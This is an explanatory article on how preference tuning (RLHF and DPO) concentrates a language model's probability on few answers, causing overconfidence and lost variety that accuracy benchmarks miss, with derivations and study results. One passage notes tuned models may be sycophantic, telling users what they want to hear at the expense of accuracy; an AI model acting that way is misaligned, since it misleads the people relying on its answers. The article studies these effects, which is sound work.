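# Side effects of preference tuning that accuracy benchmarks do not detect

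## How a language model is tuned on preferences and how it is then scored

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants begin as language models, which their developers then train further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this further training, known as preference tuning, uses judgments about which of two responses is better. Preference tuning makes models more useful, and people generally prefer the result. It can also have side effects, such as overconfidence and less varied responses, that barely change a model's score on the usual tests of correct answers.

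### From probabilities to a response

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write, and a user normally sees one of them.

A decoding method turns that distribution into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which gives the same response every time, though not necessarily the most likely response overall. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent,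 a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

### The training stages

Tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then added an executive order, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training, meaning all the training after the base model, kept the correct name but changed nearly everything else in the output.

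Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on questions with good answers. Preference tuning comes next, and its two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Many recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result, and training reinforces the correct attempts. RLVR does not use judgments about which response is preferable, so it counts as post-training but not as preference tuning. Lambert's round figures for the Tülu 3 recipe are a million examples for SFT, a million pairs for preference tuning and ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

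### What one preference pair teaches

Lambert gives an example of two responses to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. If an annotator picks the warmer response, the training record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. It doesn't show why the annotator chose that response, whether the advice was sound, or whether a third response would have done just as well.

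*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used records like this to turn its base model, GPT-3, into a family of assistants called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the team broke each ranking into pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so a good part of the signal reflected taste or error. Many developers have since replaced human judges with other language models. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) attributes this change to cost and to the variability of human raters.

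In RLHF the pairs first go to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, a score for the response. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two scores are equal, annotators should be equally likely to pick either response. If A scores 1 point higher, they should pick it about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model learns from our pair to score the warm reply above the blunt one. After thousands of similar pairs, it may learn to score warm responses higher in general, including ones that no annotator has read.

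The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of replies. It compares how much more or less probable each reply has become since tuning began, and pushes up the change for the chosen, warm reply relative to the change for the rejected, blunt one. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get a harder push. Because the objective depends on the gap between the two changes, it can improve even while the chosen reply loses probability, provided the rejected one loses more.

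Both methods need a limit on how far tuning changes the language model. A reward model is trained on a limited set of choices, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike anything in that set. A language model tuned only to raise the score will end up producing such text. The usual limit is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each response generated during RLHF, the training program compares its probability under the current model with its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The more probable the response has become relative to the reference, the larger the deduction from its reward. DPO builds the same trade-off into its comparison with the reference.

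Developers choose the size of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.02 and found that human raters rated models trained with either 0 or 2 poorly. Rafailov and colleagues expect the penalty to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The penalty may not be enough to do this, since the ideal solution under it still multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

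### What an accuracy benchmark records

An accuracy benchmark scores one answer per question against an answer key and reports the share correct. For example, Lambert's chapter on evaluation includes a multiple-choice question about which theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum and a minimum. The correct answer is C, the extreme value theorem. An evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D and count the question as correct if C has the highest, or let the model write a response and search it for the letter. Evaluators commonly ran chat models at temperature zero. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, usually run at higher temperatures, so their scores vary between runs. Lambert reports standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most such tests, even with the set-up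 held constant.

Either way, each question receives a single mark. Under the first method, a model that gives C 40 percent and the other letters 20 percent each earns the same mark as a model that gives C 99 percent. The mark does not show what the model would have answered if sampled again, or whether it would have kept C if the user had objected. Averaging the marks discards more information, because the score stays the same when a model starts getting ten questions right and ten others wrong.

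Many requests have no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models and found that about 57 percent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent were for classification or question answering.

### The "alignment tax" in the InstructGPT paper

On the InstructGPT paper's main measure, human labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. But RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. The paper called this loss an example of an "alignment tax". The table shows results on four of these tests for models with 175 billion parameters and no worked examples in the prompt. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a paragraph, while SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference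 text on a scale up to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column shows the effect of also training the model on some of GPT-3's original text during RLHF. This recovered much of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP. A stronger KL penalty was not enough, even at a hundred times the default strength on a smaller model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF was a low-tax technique.

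Judged by benchmark scores, that was fair. Later work often measured the harm from tuning the same way, as a drop in those scores. But the InstructGPT paper also contained a hint of a different side effect. One of its bias tests gives the model two sentences that differ only in a pronoun and measures how evenly the model splits its probability between them, from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). With a prompt asking for respectful language, GPT-3 scored 0.80, the final InstructGPT model 0.70 and the SFT model 0.48. The paper treated this as a finding about bias, but remarked that the tuned models seemed "more certain of their outputs" whether or not the outputs followed a stereotype.

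Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax was framed too narrowly. They compared seven base models with their released versions on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Accuracy changed by at most three points, rising in some models and falling in others, but the gap between confidence and accuracy widened in all seven.

An accuracy score can miss this kind of overconfidence, where a model's stated or implied confidence exceeds how often it is right. It can also miss other side effects of tuning. Tuned models can lose variety, giving much the same response each time to a prompt that has many good ones. They may express a narrower range of opinions than the public holds, and may represent a different perspective less faithfully when asked for one. Some tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, which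 researchers call sycophancy. Tuning can also change how persuasive a model is, meaning how far it shifts the opinions of the people who talk to it.

### Which stage is responsible?

There is often not enough evidence to attribute all of these effects to preference tuning. The easiest comparison is between a base model and the finished assistant, since developers publish those versions most often. But the finished assistant has also gone through SFT and frequently RLVR, and each stage uses its own data. Hu and colleagues make this kind of comparison. They use "instruction tuning" to mean any alignment-related post-training, so their result applies to post-training as a whole.

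Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and found that post-training on average made the models' answers worse at telling the two apart. In the two models with public checkpoints (saved copies) from every stage, this change occurred during SFT, before preference tuning started.

Checkpoints like these are the best available tool for separating the effects of each stage, and a fair number now exist. The Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its open model family along with the data, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, so researchers can measure variety or confidence after each step. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate SFT and DPO releases for the OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, among others. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares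 a base, an SFT and a further-tuned checkpoint from each of seven model families. It also notes that the data and objective at each stage differ between families, so SFT is not the same treatment in all of them.

Even with scores for each stage, it can be hard to tell which stage caused a loss, as the InstructGPT figures show. SFT accounts for about four-fifths of the fall from GPT-3 to the RLHF model on DROP, but only about a seventh on translation. When the prompt includes worked examples, GPT-3 scores 35.3 on DROP, the SFT model 35.9 and the RLHF model 27.8, so the whole loss appears at the RLHF stage. The RLHF models also didn't start from the SFT model in the table, which went through its training examples 16 times. They started from a separate SFT run with two passes and some pretraining text mixed in.

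The effects of preference tuning are even harder to isolate in newer recipes. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models together. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then training a final model to match their outputs, which is called distillation. SFT data also often comes from other assistants. Most of Tülu 3's examples were synthetic, from models that included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Such assistants have been preference-tuned themselves, so a habit that first appears at the SFT stage may have come from another model's preference tuning.

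## How preference tuning concentrates probability on a few answers

RLHF and DPO both maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability that a perfectly trained model would assign to each response. The solution isolates the effect of preference tuning from those of SFT and RLVR, which complicate comparisons between real models. With the penalties developers usually choose, it puts nearly all the probability on whatever most annotators prefer. Annotators' liking for familiar text and a property of the DPO loss can both concentrate the probability further.

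### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the tuned model's probability of writing response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over the responses that the tuned model writes. The second term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength.

Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation. Dividing everything by β doesn't change which model is best. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), both terms then fit inside one logarithm, and the quantity to maximise is the average of

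−log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] )

The values in square brackets don't add up to 1 across all responses, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, makes them probabilities and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between the tuned model and this new distribution, with a minus sign in front. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is the new distribution itself:

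π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it cancels when we compare two responses, A and B:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Tuning therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward, and much faster when β is small. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that the same difference multiplies the odds by more than 10^43 when β is 0.001, a common setting in reinforcement learning.

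With no penalty, the optimum is the single response with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this result "preference collapse" and credits it to Xiao and colleagues. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* also starts from the problem that maximising reward alone collapses a language model's distribution. In the Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence, so a small β amounts to treating the evidence as very strong.

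### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

The reward comes from annotators' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of annotators prefers A to B, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). Putting that into the formula gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved this result in an equivalent form, in which each response's probability is proportional to its preference share, raised to the power 1/β, times π_ref(y). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100.

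Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the warm or the blunt reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and 80 percent of annotators prefer the warm one, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds in the tuned model are 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, so it writes the warm reply 99.9999 percent of the time. A narrow majority grows too. The table shows how often the optimal model would write the warm reply.

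| Annotators who prefer the warm reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only a β of 1 reproduces the annotators' shares. InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 would correspond to the 50th power.

The same thing happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and training, 15 percent a universal basic income, and 10 percent lower taxes. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal model answers with the minimum wage about 99.996 percent of the time.

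A reference model that favours the less preferred reply can offset some of this effect. If it favours the blunt reply 9 to 1 and a 55 percent majority prefers the warm one, then at a β of 0.1 the tuned model still writes the blunt reply about 55 percent of the time. With an 80 percent majority, the reference model would have to favour the blunt reply by about a million to one for the tuned model to write both equally often.

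All these figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but real runs stop after a limited number of steps, and a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response independently. The figures also assume that the reward model has learned the annotators' shares exactly, on the Bradley-Terry scale. The scale matters because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a published β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

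The reward also pools all annotators into a single score. If 80 percent of them firmly prefer one answer and 20 percent firmly prefer the other, the score difference is the same as if every annotator were 80 percent sure of the first. Amplifying the majority preference silences a group in the first case but may only remove noise in the second. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, the HH-RLHF set of human preferences, where raters disagree 37 percent of the time and much of the disagreement is probably random. Rafailov and colleagues give a stronger reason for not reproducing the split in people's views, which is that a model shouldn't assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. Amplification is therefore useful when the minority is wrong and harmful when it merely has different tastes or values, but the training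 objective does not distinguish between these cases.

Slocum and colleagues also argue that the optimal model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people barely prefer it. A 51/49 split in people's preferences becomes a 98/2 split in the model's choices when β is 0.01, but only 60/40 when β is 0.1. An exact tie leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

### Annotators prefer familiar text

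An exact tie in quality may still not be a tie in reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that annotators favour text that is typical, meaning familiar and predictable. They cite psychological research in which people come to like what they have often seen, and judge text that is easy to process to be better and truer. They call this typicality bias, and they model it by adding a term to the reward:

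r(y) = r_true(y) + w log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, and w is the weight that annotators give to typicality. The logarithm of the reference model's probability stands in for typicality, because a model trained on a huge amount of text gives high probability to conventional wording. (The full equation has a noise term too, but it is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the optimum gives

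π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If annotators' preferences give any positive weight w to typicality, preference tuning raises the reference distribution to a power above 1. Among responses of equal quality, the effect is like sampling from the reference model at a temperature below 1. Requests for jokes and stories often have many equally good answers, so typicality works as a tiebreaker. This effect doesn't require annotators to disagree.

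To estimate the weight w, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of w was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 percent higher odds of being rated more helpful. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

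Four other preference datasets showed the same tendency. Across five base models, the preferred response was also the more probable one about 54 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating, and GPT-4 annotated one of them, UltraFeedback. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct responses may differ in clarity or completeness, which could make one of them both more helpful and more probable.

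The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With w at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, and a 60/40 split between two equally good responses would become 94/6. But Zhang and colleagues estimated w from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the estimate corresponds to a w of 0.0057. The exponent is then about 1.06, and the 60/40 split becomes roughly 61/39. A smaller β would strengthen the effect, though at 0.01 the split would still only reach 65/35. The data support a preference for familiar text, but they don't show that it causes most of the collapse in tuned models. (The paper's proposed remedy, a prompt that asks for several responses with their probabilities, doesn't depend on settling this.)

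### The DPO loss never stops widening the gap

When data are limited, minimizing the DPO loss can produce a more extreme policy than the optimum derived above. For each pair, the loss depends on a margin, which is β times the difference between the log-probability changes of the chosen and the rejected response. The loss always falls as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues' formula weights each pair's gradient by 1 / (1 + e^margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, and about 0.007 when the margin is 5, but it never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, a margin of 5 means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 5 × 10^21.

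If 100 people had judged the pair and 80 had chosen the warm reply, the 20 opposing labels would partly offset the other 80, and the margin would settle at about 1.4, which gives the million-to-one result from before. If the pair has only one label, 100 percent of people in the data prefer the warm reply, and the Bradley-Terry model can match that share only with an infinite difference in reward. The KL coefficient cannot prevent this, however large it is.

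Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues raised this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* in 2023, the year DPO appeared. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument that the separate reward model in RLHF helps restrain the tuned model. DPO removes that reward model, so a DPO model may drift toward giving one response all the probability. Their alternative, identity policy optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error. This penalises too wide a gap between the preferred and rejected responses as much as too narrow a gap, which keeps the tuned model's odds near the reference model's.

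In real training the model sees each pair only a few times, so the margin stays finite. DPO also often lowers the probability of both responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which this happens because the model extrapolates wrongly and moves probability to responses missing from the preference data. The distribution may still become narrower, but around responses that annotators never compared.

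### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that in common settings the KL-penalised objective itself leads to collapse onto a few answers, although Rafailov and colleagues expected the penalty to preserve variety. If the penalty weight β is small and rewards differ, the optimum concentrates probability on the responses with the highest reward. If rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds whatever the value of β, so a good response that was rare before tuning stays rare compared with one that was common. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which some researchers recommend for variety, doesn't solve either problem.

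Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to slip errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They note in an appendix that exp(r/β) is always positive, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the model can't collapse onto a single response.

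Both arguments are correct because they rest on different definitions of collapse. Juneja and colleagues count a response as preserved if it has any probability above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. The blunt reply, at one in a million, meets only the first standard, and a user would have to ask about 700,000 times to have an even chance of seeing it. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded responses as the penalty shrinks toward zero. The stricter definition is the relevant one for users because they normally see one response.

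Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximisation, which the KL term only opposes. The second account fits the formula better, since removing the KL penalty makes the collapse total. Slocum and colleagues can fairly object that one coefficient controls both diversity and closeness to the reference model. A developer who raises it to keep variety also ties the model more closely to the reference, including whatever the reference does badly.

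GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not preference tuning. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which was more likely before training. The optimum of this objective can explain a lasting preference for 1, but not the runs that settled on 2, so the training process must have added to the collapse in those runs. When the team raised the reward for good but improbable answers by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

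The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, a setup much closer to RLHF, and the losses in diversity were small. With one standard algorithm, the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.88, well within the margin of error. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192 on the paper's scale, while diversity of wording rose. Even if the optimum has hardly any variety, we can't infer from that how close a real training run will get to it.

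### Soft Preference Learning as a test

If one coefficient doing two jobs is the problem, separating the jobs should help. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the tuned model's responses are, on average, under the reference model, and entropy measures how widely the tuned model spreads its own probability. Slocum and colleagues give each its own coefficient in a method called Soft Preference Learning (SPL):

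reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimum is now proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). Setting α equal to β gives standard RLHF or DPO, and setting α to 1 keeps the annotators' shares, apart from the influence of the reference model. The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. SPL flattens the distribution over complete responses without changing their order, so the best response remains the most likely. Ordinary temperature instead flattens the distribution over each token, which gives a long response many chances to go wrong.

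In the first experiment, the team tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β at 0.1 and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, both DPO examples they printed were about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one DPO story broke down into fragments of code and stray words. SPL with a ratio of 2 produced different doctors and different relatives in readable, if slightly odd, prose. Because the starting model had already been through post-training, the experiment shows what the entropy term adds to DPO but not how much variety tuning had removed from the base model.

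The second experiment started with a Mistral-7B base model that had been through SFT and tuned it on UltraFeedback with either DPO or SPL. β was kept at 0.1 because models trained with the recipe's usual 0.01 solved substantially fewer problems. Each model then attempted problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics), 128 times per problem. Best-of-N accuracy, like pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. The table gives percentages, with the SPL ratio in brackets.

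| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | SPL (1.1), 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | DPO at temperature 1.1, 128 attempts | SPL (1.1), 128 attempts | SPL (1.2), 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 22.5 | 18.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
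| MATH, medium | 5.4 | 3.4 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

SPL helped only on hard problems with many attempts. Its variety lowers accuracy on a single attempt, because DPO concentrates its probability on the approach most likely to work. When that approach fails, repeating it doesn't help, and 30 to 40 percent of DPO's 128 final answers were repeats. SPL's advantage also depended on the settings. On hard GSM8K problems, it beat DPO by almost 10 points with a ratio of 1.1 but did worse than DPO with a ratio of 1.2. When the team added min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are very improbable compared with the likeliest one, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems.

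These ratios also leave the model far from proportional representation. With β at 0.1 and a ratio of 1.2, the formula still turns an 80/20 preference into a probability of about 99.999 percent for the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high ratios and that a middle setting worked best. In their experiments, more weight on entropy produced more variety, as the theory predicts, but they didn't test whether the frequencies of a tuned model's responses follow the predicted power of the annotators' shares.

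The third experiment measured calibration on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, using the models' probabilities for the letters A to D. DPO made calibration worse than it was in the initial SFT model, which fits the prediction that concentrated probability produces overconfidence, including on wrong answers. Raising the SPL ratio reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, until it was lower than the SFT model's. Accuracy stayed about the same, and at ratios slightly above 1 it was a little higher than DPO's. But multiple-choice answers are single tokens, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary temperature adjustment after training corrects this kind of overconfidence well.

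## Why an accuracy score can stay the same while the model changes

Preference tuning can concentrate a model's probability on a few answers without changing which answer is most likely. Under greedy scoring, only the most likely answer to each question counts. If that answer stays the same for every question, the accuracy score does too, however much the probabilities change.

### The argument and a worked example

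On a multiple-choice question, replace each letter's probability p with f(p), where f is any increasing function, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The largest probability is still the largest, so the mark doesn't change. If this holds for every question, it holds for the total. (Strictly, only the top answer has to keep its place. The others can change order freely.)

A model that gives the four options of every question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 is perfectly calibrated if each option is right exactly that often. Raising these probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them changes them to about 0.9957, 0.0041, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would have the same effect, as would ideal preference tuning with β at 0.25 if annotators' preferences among the options matched the model's original probabilities. A β of 0.25 is milder tuning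 than the usual 0.01 to 0.1.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most likely answer | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence in that answer | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of one random sample | 42% | 60% |
| Ten samples include the right answer, all questions | 91% | 61% |
| Ten samples include the right answer, questions where the second option is right | 89% | 4% |

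All the answers have the same confidence, so the ECE is the gap between 0.996 and 0.60. An evaluator who used greedy scoring would report no change. One who drew a single random sample per question would report a gain of 18 points, from 42 percent (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) to about 60 percent, because the model now varies its answers less and nearly always gives its best guess.

In this example, setting the temperature to 5 reverses the damage by restoring the original probabilities. Real tuning also changes each response's probability according to its reward, so a single temperature setting may not reverse the damage.

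*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that go unnoticed because nobody took the right measurement. The overconfidence in the example is usually of the second kind, because an evaluator who compares letter probabilities already has the numbers needed to compute the ECE. Bajaj also cites a study that shows the same pattern in a case that did not involve preference tuning. The accuracy of deployed AI agents stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while their output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

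### How often does tuning change the top answer?

The argument is exact for answers of one token. For longer responses, tuning can keep the complete responses in the same order of probability and still change the greedy output. In an example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), a model can write three responses: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. Greedy decoding starts with "b", because the two responses that begin with "b" have a total probability of 0.6. Raising the three probabilities to the fifth power and renormalizing them keeps their order but gives "ab" a probability of 0.68, so greedy decoding starts with "a" and produces "ab" instead.

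Sharpening can therefore change the score on a benchmark that grades written-out solutions, and may well raise it. Karan and Du sampled from base models as if the probabilities of whole responses had been raised to a power. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this method nearly matched the single-attempt accuracy of models trained with RLVR, although it involved no training. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the method beats ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well.

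Sharpening also does not explain some of the gains from RLVR. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, while sampling from the sharpened base model brought no consistent gain. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. They differed at about 4 percent of positions, and the substitutions recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Changing the top token at a few positions can affect accuracy this much because everything the model writes afterwards depends on those tokens.

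Assistants trained with both SFT and RLHF show a similar pattern of sparse changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in the top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens whose rankings changed most were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety disclaimers. In an example about a dog breed, the base model already ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first.

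These figures can't be credited to preference tuning alone, because two assistants in the same study that had only been through SFT had similarly few large shifts, at 5 to 7 percent of tokens. *Nudging* (2024) reports that over 80 percent of large shifts between base and aligned models occurred where the base model was unsure, meaning that its top token had a probability below 0.5. Only 11 percent of all positions met that condition. This suggests that, on a benchmark, tuning would mainly change answers to questions where the base model was already unsure.

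Accuracy sometimes falls, as it did on several tests of InstructGPT. *MaPPO* (2025) gives a cleaner test of preference tuning because it applied DPO to a model that had already been through post-training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 30.2 to 27.5, though GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the drop could be noise. TruthfulQA fell from 53.7 to 51.5, MMLU barely changed, from 62.4 to 62.7, and GSM8K rose from 73.4 to 75.5. An iterative version of DPO raised TruthfulQA to 60.7, so whether a score rises or falls depends on the training method as well as the test.

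Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's top answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, separately counts the questions that went from right to wrong after post-training and those that went from wrong to right. After SFT or reinforcement learning, base models showed moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, and low to moderate losses overall.

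### Pass@k and the answers a model no longer finds

The last two rows of the worked example use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It needs the same questions and answer key as an accuracy benchmark, but more samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the usual way to estimate it. For each problem, generate n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is

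pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n without replacement are all wrong.

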